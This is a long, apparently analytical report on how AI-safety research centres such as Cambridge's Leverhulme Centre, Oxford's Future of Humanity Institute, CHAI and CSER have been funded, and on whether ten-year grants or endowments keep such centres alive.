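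Glasgow also suggests that the university pay for about one research student for every £1 million of grant, or ten for a £10 million centre. The university may also waive fees for some international students, offer facilities at low or no charge, and supply administrative staff. Departments must approve a budget that shows a shortfall of at least 10 per cent. If Glasgow measures the shortfall against the grant, a £10 million award would cost the university at least £1 million over the life of the award.

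The Trust's plans also imply a large contribution from universities. Times Higher Education's *£100 million investment ‘shows confidence’ in blue-sky research* (2025) reported that each centre in the 2027 round would support around 40 to 50 academics. Divided among 45 people, £1 million a year is about £22,000 each, well short of a salary, so other sources must pay most of those academics for most of their time.

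A centre with a long grant still depends on its university. The director needs departments to release staff, and a department with a shrinking budget may want its lecturers back in the classroom. But a university that has supplied students and staff time for ten years has some reason to keep the centre. Departments may also start to teach the centre's subject themselves, which would give its researchers somewhere to work when the grant ends.

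### A permanent trust that makes temporary grants

The Leverhulme Trust is itself funded by a bequest from the first Viscount Leverhulme, who died in 1925 and left some of his shares in the soap maker Lever Brothers in trust. The income was to go to certain trade charities and to scholarships for research and education, with the trustees choosing the purposes. In 1983 the High Court approved an arrangement that separated the two causes, and since then the Trust has supported only research and education.

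The Leverhulme Trust's funds were worth £4.0 billion at the end of 2024, according to its *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024*. Almost half of its investments were still in shares of Unilever, the company that Lever Brothers became part of. Each year the Trust withdraws 3 per cent of the five-year average value of its investments, which is about £118 million on an average of £3.94 billion. The trustees plan to spend £120 million a year. The Trust aims to earn 7 per cent a year after fees so that the capital keeps up with inflation.

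At that rate, the Trust needs about £33 million of capital to support a centre that costs £1 million a year. After ten years, the Trust still has the £33 million and can spend the income on a centre for another subject. If it had endowed the Cambridge centre instead, the capital would have belonged to Cambridge and been reserved for the study of AI for as long as the gift agreement required.

The arrangement also protects centres from poor stock market returns. The Trust's investments returned 0.2 per cent in 2023 and 18.3 per cent in 2024, but a centre with an agreed grant does not have to cut its staff after a bad year. The arrangement does not protect centres from inflation. The Trust awarded £10 million for a centre in 2015 and is offering up to £10 million in 2027. If prices rise by an average of 3 per cent a year between those dates, £10 million will buy about 30 per cent less in 2027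 than it did in 2015.

The Trust's history is a partial answer to Turgot and Rosenwald, who thought permanent funds would eventually serve needs that had disappeared. Leverhulme could not have foreseen research on artificial intelligence, but "research and education" was broad enough to cover it ninety years later. His trustees can change subjects without asking a court, so they avoid the trouble that Mullanphy's fund for stranded travellers ran into. The Trust describes almost all of its £4.0 billion as free reserves, which suggests that its trustees preserve the capital by choice and could spend more of it.

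However, the Trust gets most of the benefits of permanence under this arrangement. Its director, Anna Vignoles, told Times Higher Education that the kind of research it supports might take many more decades to produce benefits, and that other funders found it hard to be so patient. The Trust can wait that long, but a centre with a ten-year grant has to find another funder well before then.

### Teaching, projects and a new institute

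The Cambridge centre began receiving other funding several years before its ten-year grant ended. In early 2022 the University of Cambridge announced a grant of nearly €2 million from Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, as part of a package of almost €4 million shared with the University of Bonn. The money was for research on how AI can entrench inequalities of gender, class and race, and on design principles to help developers prevent this. Cambridge's share was roughly a sixth of the Leverhulme grant, but it was for a single project.

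Other funders paid for smaller pieces of work. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, supported a project on how to evaluate the abilities of AI systems. *Research Assistant (Part Time, Fixed Term)* advertised a post on that project for about nine hours a week. In 2023, *Research Associate to Kinds of intelligence (Fixed Term)* advertised a post on a two-year study with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that linked tests of AI to the tasks people do at work.

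In 2021 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence launched a master's course in AI ethics for people working in industry. It later added an MPhil, a full-time research degree, in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. In February 2023 it was looking for a half-time associate director to run these courses and develop a doctoral programme, further master's degrees and short courses for executives. Student fees could give a centre income that does not depend on any one donor, although Cambridge does not seem to have published what the courses earn or how much of it reaches the centre.

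Courses also give a university a reason to create academic posts. The Institute for Technology and Humanity, the centre's present home, later announced six new faculty members who would teach. Two were assistant professors at the Leverhulme Centre: Dorian Peters, who works on ethical design, and Lucius Caviola, who studies the social science of AI. The institute did not say where the salaries came from, but if the university pays them from its general budget, these posts may do more to keep the centre going than another project grant would.

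Cambridge had set up the institute in November 2023 to bring three centres together. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, these were the Leverhulme Centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which develops AI systems as well as studying them. The institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities. Its first director was Stephen Cave, a philosopher who was already running the Leverhulme Centre.

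The move probably made the centre more secure within Cambridge. It now shares an institute manager with the other two centres, and its academic director helps run the body directly above it. The Future of Humanity Institute, by contrast, answered to a philosophy faculty that had other priorities. But the move also made the Leverhulme Centre less separate than its founders had planned. The university could now close it or merge it with another centre while keeping the institute, the courses and many of the staff.

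### The tenth year

In October 2025 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence looked for someone to lead it while Cave served as co-director of the institute. Its advertisement, *Research professor and executive director*, describes a one-year job from January 2026, for three days a week. Only people already working at Cambridge could apply, and the centre preferred to take someone on secondment. The duties included fundraising and planning the centre's funding strategy.

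Rachel Adams took up the post in 2026, and Cave remained academic director. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*, she is the founder and chief executive of the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on the fair use and regulation of AI. Her appointment gave the centre a leader who has run an organisation outside a university. But a part-time post advertised for a single year is a weak basis for long-term fundraising, since a large gift can take longer than that to negotiate.

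By then the centre had lost its partner at Oxford. In February 2023 it still listed Oxford alongside Imperial and Berkeley, but the October 2025 advertisement named only Imperial and Berkeley. The likeliest reason is that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. The institute depended on decisions at Oxford, so the ten-year grant to Cambridge could not protect it. Neither university seems to have explained the change.

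In the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the centre also invites public donations and seeks partnerships with philanthropists and with companies that share its aim of making AI a force for good. The appeal to companies matters because of the Abdallas' argument about technology firms. The Leverhulme Trust, whose money came from soap and which funds many other subjects, had little stake in what the centre concluded about AI. A company that sells AI systems would have a much larger stake, and the centre would need to decide what such a company could ask for in return for funding.

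Some gifts have been small. A member of the community at Hughes Hall, a Cambridge college, paid for an eighteen-month research fellowship on the economic, social and climate effects of AI data centres, to begin in spring 2026. The college and the centre advertised it as *Research Fellow in AI, Climate, and Society*. The centre was also recruiting a researcher for two years from May 2026 to study how people judge the moral standing of digital minds, according to the University of Cambridge's *Postdoctoral Research Associate In Digital Minds (Fixed Term)* (2026). That post should run until 2028, so the centre was planning beyond its first ten years.

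### Whether the Trust extended the grant

Neither Cambridge nor the Trust seems to have announced when the grant ends or whether it has been extended. Ten years would run to December 2025 if counted from the award, to October 2026 if counted from the centre's opening, and to spring 2027 if counted from April 2017, when most of the research jobs were due to start. The grant may therefore have ended already, or it may be close to its end.

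The Leverhulme Trust's accounts make an early extension of the Cambridge grant unlikely. The Trust reported no spending on new awards under its research centres scheme in 2023 or 2024. In March 2025 it chose three centres, on how people can live in space, slavery in war, and the interactions between human life and artificial intelligence. It described all three as new, so the AI award does not appear to be an extension of the Cambridge grant. The award shows that the Trust was still interested in AI but preferred to back another centre.

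The centre has described its funding inconsistently. In 2023 it told job applicants that the Trust funded it, but in October 2025 it said that it had started in 2016 with a major grant from the Trust. The change might mean that the centre no longer expected to depend on Leverhulme money. Yet the *About the project* page on its website still describes it as "Funded by the Leverhulme Trust", while listing only the two remaining partners. That page may be out of date, as may any wording reused from earlier job advertisements.

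The 2027 competition would be of little help with an immediate shortage, since outlines are not due until June. After the previous call, in 2024, the Trust took until March 2025 to decide. To win a second grant, the centre would first have to persuade Cambridge to choose its bid over those from every other subject in the university. It would also have to satisfy the rule against duplicating existing work, which at Cambridge would most obviously include the centre's own. A bid for something clearly new would have a better chance, but would not simply continue the old programme.

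### Did ten years make the centre last?

The centre has survived its first decade. In 2026 it had a new executive director and was still hiring, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* listed an associate professor who ran its MPhil. The ten-year grant probably helped by giving staff time to set up courses and build a record that other funders could judge, which would have been hard on a three-year grant.

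There are other possible explanations. Public interest in AI grew enormously after 2016, and a Cambridge centre on AI ethics might have attracted money in those years however it had started. Cambridge also had its own reasons for wanting to teach the subject. The grant might even have delayed the search for lasting funds, because the centre would not need new money for years. There is no direct evidence of such a delay, and the centre seems to have started looking reasonably early, judging by the courses and the Mercator grant.

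The long grant did less for individual researchers. In 2024 the centre advertised an assistant teaching professorship, initially for twelve months, and many of its other posts have lasted two years or less. Most of the shorter posts were for particular projects, so they do not show how long posts funded by the Leverhulme grant lasted. By 2023 former staff had found tenured and other positions at Toronto, Glasgow, Oxford and the London School of Economics. This partly fulfils Ó hÉigeartaigh's hope of lasting careers, although those people had to leave the centre to get them.

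The centre's subject also widened as new funders arrived. The founders' technical question of how to align AI with human values is now part of a programme that also covers feminist AI, consciousness and the natural environment. Some of this breadth was there from the start, and the DARPA and OECD projects on measuring what AI systems can do are useful for safety. But every replacement grant was for a specific subject, whereas the original grant had let the centre choose its own ten projects.

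The centre's yearly income by source, from 2016 until a few years after the Leverhulme money ends, would largely show whether it has found a lasting replacement. A list of the salaries Cambridge has agreed to pay permanently would also help, because a centre with five such posts is much safer than one with twenty people on project grants. Testing whether ten-year grants in general make centres last would require comparing all four centres the Trust chose in 2015, over time, with the proposals that narrowly lost. If the winners still employed researchers in 2030 and most of the losing teams had broken up, the case for long grants would be much stronger.

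## When the university closes a funded centre: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford started with three years of funding, compared with ten for the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge. For its first decade it relied on a series of fairly small grants. Then a single funder gave it more than it could spend. When it closed in April 2024, it had lost the support of its faculty, although philanthropists had been willing to fund it.

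### An endowed school with temporary institutes

In June 2005 James Martin, who had made his fortune in computing, gave Oxford £60 million for an interdisciplinary research school, according to *Oxford tackles the future* (Physics Today, 2005). *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a journalist's account of the institute, puts the gift at more than £70 million and calls it the largest Oxford had received until then. Martin later pledged another $50 million, which other donors matched, and the Oxford Martin School used this money to support 19 projects.

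Martin's first gift endowed the school, not the institutes inside it. CORDIS's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a European Commission notice, put the school's income at £3 million a year, with no end date. That is 5 per cent of £60 million, close to an ordinary payout rate. The money paid for a permanent hub, with a director, a small staff and about ten fellows, and for a set of research institutes that could change over time. All but one of the first institutes received three years of funding, based on project outlines with clearly defined objectives.

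The Oxford Martin School has kept to this plan. Its programmes last two to five years and cost between £250,000 and £1 million, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Oxford Martin School*. The school's *Opportunities for research funding*, a call with a February 2026 deadline, required applicants to explain how their project would continue after the school's funding ended. The school has called itself a "kickstarter", and after its first ten years it reported that many of its programmes had become independently funded institutes.

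This arrangement is much like the Leverhulme Trust's, except that the university holds the permanent fund. Martin's endowment made the school permanent, but the Future of Humanity Institute had to find other funders or keep winning extensions.

### Research that paid the bills

The institute's main sources of money, as Sandberg lists them, were these:

| Funder | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
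| Oxford Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | Starting grant and extensions |
| Oxford Martin School | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Donations |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million | Unrestricted |

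Sandberg attributes 60 per cent of the institute's funding between 2005 and 2016 to the Martin School, 20 per cent to Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors. These shares appear to leave out the 2015 AI safety grants and the EU's money for the human enhancement project, so the school probably provided rather less than 60 per cent of the institute's income.

The first grant was roughly £200,000 a year. In those years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, Nick Bostrom, and they felt strong pressure to publish papers that other academics would recognise as normal work. The pressure also affected hiring, because members of the wider faculty sat on appointment panels and wanted candidates whose work they could understand.

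Between November 2005 and July 2007 the small team published, by its own count, 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg thinks that a fair amount of this may have served the terms of a grant more than the institute's own purposes. He quotes an online comment from the period that blames the scattered output on a lack of unrestricted funds and of any guarantee of future funding. The commenter also worried that the less relevant work would put off private donors. That would have left the institute even more dependent on restricted grants.

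The Amlin project is an example of research whose subject came from the funder. Insurers rely on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes, and Amlin wanted to know whether an error in those models could make many companies fail at once. The institute's researchers studied the question for several years and in 2015 produced a system for scoring the risk. Sandberg considers the work useful but not a natural fit for the institute, which later passed it to another group at Oxford.

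However, the institute did its best-known work on AI in this period. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. The institute hired its first two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Short grants did not prevent the move into AI. The Martin School's second award was for studying the social effects of future technologies in general, so Bostrom could follow his new interest without looking for a new funder. The Amlin money lasted about as long but was for a specific research question.

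### More money than the institute could spend

The success of *Superintelligence* attracted much larger funders. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant of £13.3 million was more than three times the total that the Martin School, Amlin and private individuals had previously given. According to Sandberg, it was the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history at the time. The institute grew to about 40 staff. It let researchers form their own teams, for example on biosecurity, and started a programme that gave promising young researchers two years to develop their ideas.

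Much of that grant remained unspent because, according to Sandberg, the faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped the institute from hiring. He does not say how much was left, and there seems to be no public record of whether it went back to Open Philanthropy.

According to Ough, the institute had become larger than the faculty that handled its appointments, and it employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. This was a serious handicap for an institute that needed computer scientists and biologists.

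Spending money on anything else could be just as slow. After the funder and the university had approved one small grant, institute staff had to read and write 308 emails before the money reached the institute's account, by an administrator's count. During the pandemic, Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the institute, wanted to expand a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19. He told Ough that a philanthropic funder had offered the money but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

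These examples all come from the institute's side, and universities have reasons to check how a charity's money is used to pay contractors. But Hansmann's case for a financial reserve depends on an institution being able to use the money to hire staff when it needs them. After 2018 the institute had the money but often could not hire.

### The governance team leaves

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was the institute's largest team when it left in 2021. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, had come to Oxford in 2017 to build it. Sandberg blames the faculty's restrictions for its departure, but GovAI, in its announcement, attributed it to the university's response when Dafoe had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The university told the group that he could not hold both posts and that this put its status as an Oxford centre in question.

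The two explanations are compatible. GovAI had already considered becoming a non-profit because it expected much lower administrative costs, and most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. The dispute over Dafoe's job gave it a reason to act. The change took several months, according to Garfinkel, who became acting director while Dafoe became president. When it relaunched, GovAI said its new legal form gave it more flexibility and that it would do more to build up the field.

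Leaving the university created a different independence problem for GovAI. A reader of the first announcement objected that having a DeepMind employee as co-leader would give the group a severe conflict of interest whenever it studied the regulation of AI companies. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would take no part in the relevant decisions. It later published a policy of not accepting money from private companies. Its early funders as a non-profit included Open Philanthropy, the biggest donor to its former institute.

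GovAI had no endowment when it left, and it outlived the institute. By 2025 Ough counted it among the organisations that help shape how society manages AI. This comparison cannot prove that independence was the reason, since demand for research on AI policy rose sharply after 2021 and would have helped GovAI anywhere. Still, both groups had philanthropic support, and only GovAI, which could sign its own employment contracts, was able to keep growing.

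### The freeze and the closure

Several former staff told Ough that relations with the faculty worsened after a new chair took over in 2018. The freeze on hiring and fundraising followed in 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and writes that the institute could sometimes negotiate exceptions. He attributes the hiring freeze to the university, while the Future of Humanity Institute blamed the faculty. Who imposed it matters because moving to another faculty could have freed the institute from the philosophy faculty's rules but not from the university's.

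The freeze was effective because nearly everyone at the institute had a fixed-term contract. Researchers left as their contracts ended or better offers came, and the institute could not replace them, so the faculty did not have to dismiss anybody. By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size. Tanya Singh, who had run much of its administration, also left that month, and the faculty lent the institute a part-time administrator to cover some of her hours. The institute also lost the ability to update its own website that year.

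The institute asked Open Philanthropy to appeal to the vice-chancellor, Oxford's chief executive, to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the appeal was badly received. Open Philanthropy had made the largest donation the faculty had ever received, but the appeal did not end the freeze. A funder can threaten not to renew its grant, but this threat has little effect on a faculty that does not want the work to continue.

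In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom told Ough that it set the institute back administratively by about a year.

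In January 2023, Bostrom published and apologised for an email from 1996 in which he had used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any work for the institute. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere, and he returned to his post.

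To save the institute, senior staff discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, leaving the university, or handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom kept control of research. Staff valued their connection with Oxford and were reluctant to leave. The talks with the physicists failed, and some staff suspected that the philosophy faculty had blocked the move, though they seem to have offered no proof.

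In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come to ask for his computer back.

### What each side has said

Oxford has said very little about the closure, and neither of the two statements described here gives a reason for it. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, quotes a spokesperson who called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the research team for an important contribution. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so.

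Bostrom says the reason the university gave him was that it did not have the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. He asked whether the 1996 email had played any part, and the university told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted this account, but the faculty has never published its own reasons.

A shortage of administrators is plausible, given the trouble the faculty had in hiring for the institute before the freeze. But within four months Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, which already housed the Institute for Ethics in AI. This makes the explanation less convincing, because the faculty evidently had room for research on AI, although a new lab may have needed much less administration than an institute that had once employed 40 people.

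Bostrom and Sandberg blame the university's bureaucracy. Sandberg writes of a "gradual suffocation", and Cherwell quotes Bostrom on a "pressure to conform". Bostrom told Ough that the faculty thought of hiring as replacing one specialist in ancient philosophy with another every forty years, whereas his institute changed its subjects as new questions came up. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's magazine version of the same story, Bostrom adds that he wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

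Some of the most useful evidence comes from former staff who criticised the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later helped found the Leverhulme Centre, wrote that the institute had constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative. The faculty reprimanded staff for travelling without risk assessments and for using the wrong email service. The faculty once paid the monthly charges on a SIM card the institute had bought for a visitor and forgotten to cancel. None of these lapses was serious, but they took up the time of a faculty already short of administrators.

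Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued articles in prestigious philosophy journals, while the institute valued ideas that might improve the world. The institute's work therefore earned it little credit with the people who controlled its posts. The problem worsened as its funding became less restricted, because researchers no longer needed to write conventional papers to satisfy a grantmaker.

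Almost everything known about the closure comes from people who worked at the institute. The faculty chair declined to speak to Ough, whose article appeared in a magazine that receives money from Open Philanthropy. The accounts agree well enough to show that the relationship had broken down and that both sides contributed, but not whether administrative strain, academic disdain, the institute's conduct or its damaged reputation mattered most to the faculty.

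### Sandberg's lessons

In his final report, Sandberg admits that the institute did not invest enough in university politics to form a stable relationship with its faculty. Staff also misjudged several times how other parts of the university would take what they said. He advises a successor to find friendly people who can interpret between the two cultures. He also thinks the institute kept the informal habits of a small group for too long and somewhat failed to find a structure that suited its later size.

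Sandberg concludes that "long-term funding and less topically restricted funding is more valuable than big funding". He reasons that the institute did its best work by choosing subjects before they were fashionable and staying with them, which requires stability. The early years support his point about restrictions, because the narrow grants pulled researchers away from their main questions. The evidence for long-term funding is weaker, because the institute never had a long guarantee to compare with its short grants, and repeated extensions from one sympathetic donor gave it nine years of fairly steady support.

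Sandberg is more comfortable with short contracts for people. Dismissing anyone at Oxford was practically impossible, he writes, so the institute offered contracts of two or three years and renewed those that worked out. It offered extensions to only about 30 per cent of the people it hired. The short contracts let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates, and Sandberg believes they favoured people who loved the work over those who mainly wanted a career.

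Adam Smith would have approved of this policy, because nobody at the institute could draw a salary for life while neglecting the work. But it had a drawback that Sandberg does not discuss. An institute whose staff all hold short contracts can disappear within three years if someone outside it controls renewals. The arrangement suited Bostrom while he decided who stayed, and later the faculty when it wanted the institute to end. Researchers who wanted a settled career also had to look elsewhere, even when the institute had plenty of money.

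Sandberg also finds some consolation in the closure, because the institute at least did not outlive its time. He writes that organisations can lose their purpose and go on using resources that others need, which was also Turgot's complaint about foundations. But the institute was still starting new work near the end, including a programme on whether AI systems could be conscious, so it is a poor example of an organisation that had lost its purpose.

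### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute, founded in the same faculty in 2018, took a more conventional approach. It used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how people can do the most good. Its staff published on AI catastrophes and on how to design AI systems that do not resist being switched off, although reducing harm from AI was not its stated purpose. Many of its papers appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and it ran a training programme for economists, several of whom went on to leading universities. Ough describes it as less zany than the Future of Humanity Institute and easier for other academics to understand.

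The Global Priorities Institute also seems to have kept hiring while the Future of Humanity Institute could not. When Ough's book went to press in mid-2025, he could present it as the institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. It closed a few weeks later, at the end of July 2025, after seven years. Its announcement gave no reason.

Neither Oxford nor the institute's directors or funders seem to have publicly explained the closure. The institute did rely on renewable grants, including two totalling about £2.4 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for its operating costs, on top of earlier support in February 2023. Its second director, Vivalt, also had a permanent job elsewhere. She explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was on leave from the University of Toronto and would return in the autumn to teach.

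The institute may have closed because a grant ended, its leaders wanted to move on, or the faculty decided against keeping it. If it was meant to continue, good academic conduct was not enough to keep it open. One of its researchers, Lucius Caviola, is now an assistant professor at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, so at least part of its work moved to another university.

### Would an endowment have saved them?

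If Open Philanthropy had given the Future of Humanity Institute its £13.3 million in 2018 as an endowment instead of as money to spend, a 4 per cent payout would have produced £532,000 a year, enough for about five researchers at £100,000 each. The institute could not have grown to 40 people on that. The payout would have continued during the freeze, but the institute would still have needed the faculty's permission to fill a vacancy. The unspent money would have built up in an Oxford account, much as the unspent grant did.

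After the closure, the faculty might have spent the payout on its new AI lab, if the gift's terms allowed it. Some donors would count that as a success, but it would not have kept Bostrom's team together.

Endowed chairs would have protected a few people better. The faculty ended the institute by letting fixed-term contracts run out, which it could not have done to a permanent professor. Two or three chairs might have kept a small group at Oxford through the freeze, with the standing to argue its case inside the faculty. But Bostrom would have lost some of the flexibility that Sandberg valued, because he could not have replaced a professor who proved a poor choice.

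The terms of the gift might have mattered more than its size or length. A donor could have insisted that the institute be free to move to another faculty with its money, or that Oxford return any unspent money if it stopped the institute from hiring. Open Philanthropy was in a strong position to ask for such terms in 2018, before it gave the university the money, but the public record does not show whether it did. Open Philanthropy could also have paid for extra administrators in the faculty, which would have directly addressed the shortage that Oxford later gave as its reason. Philanthropists tend to find such spending dull, but it might have allowed the institute to use much more of the £13.3 million.

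The survival of the Oxford Martin School is the one piece of evidence from Oxford in favour of endowment. *20 Years of Impact* (2025) reported that the school had supported more than 100 programmes and was starting four more, and in it the vice-chancellor praised the founder's generosity. After the Future of Humanity Institute closed, Toby Ord, one of its senior philosophers, worked on AI governance at the school for a time. But the school has its own director and management committee and works across faculties, so its endowment is not the only difference between it and the institute. It has also lasted partly by dropping subjects, which a centre devoted to AI safety cannot do.

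Whether an endowment would have saved the Global Priorities Institute depends on why it closed. If its grants ran out, an endowment large enough to pay its core staff would probably have kept it open. If the faculty wanted it closed, or its leaders had lost interest, the money would have made little difference.

The faculty's minutes from 2018 to 2023 would do much to settle whether an endowment would have helped the Future of Humanity Institute. If they show that the faculty feared having to pay for staff after the grants ended, permanent money would have met the objection. If they are mostly about workload, broken rules or the institute's reputation, an endowment would have left the main problem unsolved. It would also help to know how much of the 2018 grant remained, and whether a hiring freeze kept any endowed post in the faculty empty during those years.

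## How steady the income is: renewable grants and endowments compared

Most directors worry more about losing a funder than about being closed while they still have money, as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge have both relied on renewable grants for at least ten years. CHAI's money has come mainly from one funder, and CSER's from many. An endowment would have spared both centres the work of renewing grants, but endowment income can fall too.

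### One large funder: CHAI at Berkeley

CHAI does technical research on AI safety. Its founder, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wants to build AI systems that are uncertain about what people prefer, so that they act cautiously and allow people to switch them off.

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, an average of about $1.1 million a year, to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), Stuart Russell already had about $2.1 million from other sources, including $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He had committed most of it, or soon would, and did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. He thought CHAI could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year.

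Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give CHAI a large sum soon. Russell had applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result. It also forecast a 50 per cent chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation among Open Philanthropy's advisers.

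Open Philanthropy then added to its support several times:

| Date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Berkeley | Starting CHAI, over five years |
| July 2017 | $403,890 | BERI | Contractors and part-time staff to help CHAI |
| November 2019 | $200,000 | Berkeley | Students and postdocs, over two years |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | BERI | Machine learning researchers and other support, over two years |
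| After November 2019 | $1,126,160 | BERI | A computing cluster |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | Berkeley | Renewal, over five years |

These awards total $19.9 million, excluding a further grant in January 2019 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit outside the university. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) explains that BERI's role was to hire people to assist CHAI. BERI later also took on buying CHAI's computers and hired a part-time administrator to look after them. The Future of Humanity Institute had struggled to hire through its faculty, and supporting an outside body like BERI is one way for a funder to avoid that problem.

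The renewal came about seven months before the first five years ended and paid $2.4 million a year, more than twice as much as the first grant. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2021) dates the renewal to January 2021 and notes that the amount changed in April 2024. The change was probably an increase of $500,000 to $600,000, because the three grants to Berkeley now total $17.7 million, while EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put Open Philanthropy's total at just over $17.1 million in June 2022.

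The same EA Forum entry records two smaller funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given just under $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds a little more than $120,000. On those figures, Open Philanthropy supplied 95 per cent of CHAI's money. Including the $2.1 million that Russell had before the centre opened lowers the share to about 85 per cent. Gifts from individuals would lower it further, but CHAI does not seem to have published their amounts. Russell (2022) wrote in *CHAI Progress Report* that the centre's support came mainly from "donor organizations and individuals", which is accurate but gives little idea of how much came from a single donor.

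Without Open Philanthropy, CHAI would have lost most of its students and support staff but few of its leaders. In 2022 it had nine faculty investigators, roughly 25 doctoral students, a handful of postdocs and a staff of five. The investigators Open Philanthropy listed in 2016 were all professors at Berkeley, Cornell or Michigan, and universities normally pay their professors whether or not a centre's grant continues. Russell and his colleagues could have kept working on AI safety with fewer people. The Future of Humanity Institute had almost nobody whose salary would have continued without grants.

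CHAI was slow to get government money. It held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022, six years after it opened, with support from the National Science Foundation. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) still described the centre as relying on gifts from independent donors.

The second five-year term should have ended in January 2026, counting from the award, or in August 2026, counting from the end of the first grant. Neither Berkeley nor the funder, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, seems to have announced a third. CHAI was still active that summer. Its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) describes a four-day meeting in June for about 250 invited guests, somewhat larger than the 2023 workshop, the biggest until then. But a workshop costs little compared with supporting 25 doctoral students, so it is little evidence of whether the centre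 can pay for them until they graduate.

### Many funders: CSER at Cambridge

CSER studies existential risks, including those from AI, biotechnology and climate change. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, announced it in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, posted the following year, Tallinn's seed gift paid for lectures, workshops, public outreach, staff time for writing grant applications, and part of the time of a manager from the Future of Humanity Institute.

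CSER's first big application was to the European Research Council, for a five-year programme large enough to employ a full research team. It passed two rounds and failed in the last. By then CSER had found two more private donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, in addition to Tallinn, and it kept applying elsewhere. A centre with no seed money might well have closed after that rejection.

CSER's first large grant with a published amount came in October 2015. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* lists it as $2,744,668 over three years. It ended in September 2018, and the next Templeton grant, described in the foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*, did not start until December 2019. That grant was worth $1,606,435, also over three years. CSER therefore went fourteen months without Templeton project money and then received 41 per cent less per year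 from Templeton than before.

The centre still grew. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a Cambridge research charity, with matching gifts from philanthropists and foundations. They said the money would allow CSER to expand its research between 2019 and 2024. They thanked ten funders by name, including an investment firm and foundations interested in the environment, so the centre could have survived the loss of any one of them.

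The largest funder's share cannot be calculated, because CSER and the Isaac Newton Trust do not seem to have published the size of the five-year grant. The Templeton foundation gave $4.35 million in all, and known gifts from two other funders come to $1.2 million. Templeton's share of these gifts is 78 per cent, but its share of all the funding must be well below that once the Isaac Newton money and the matching gifts are included. The Isaac Newton Trust may even have given more than Templeton.

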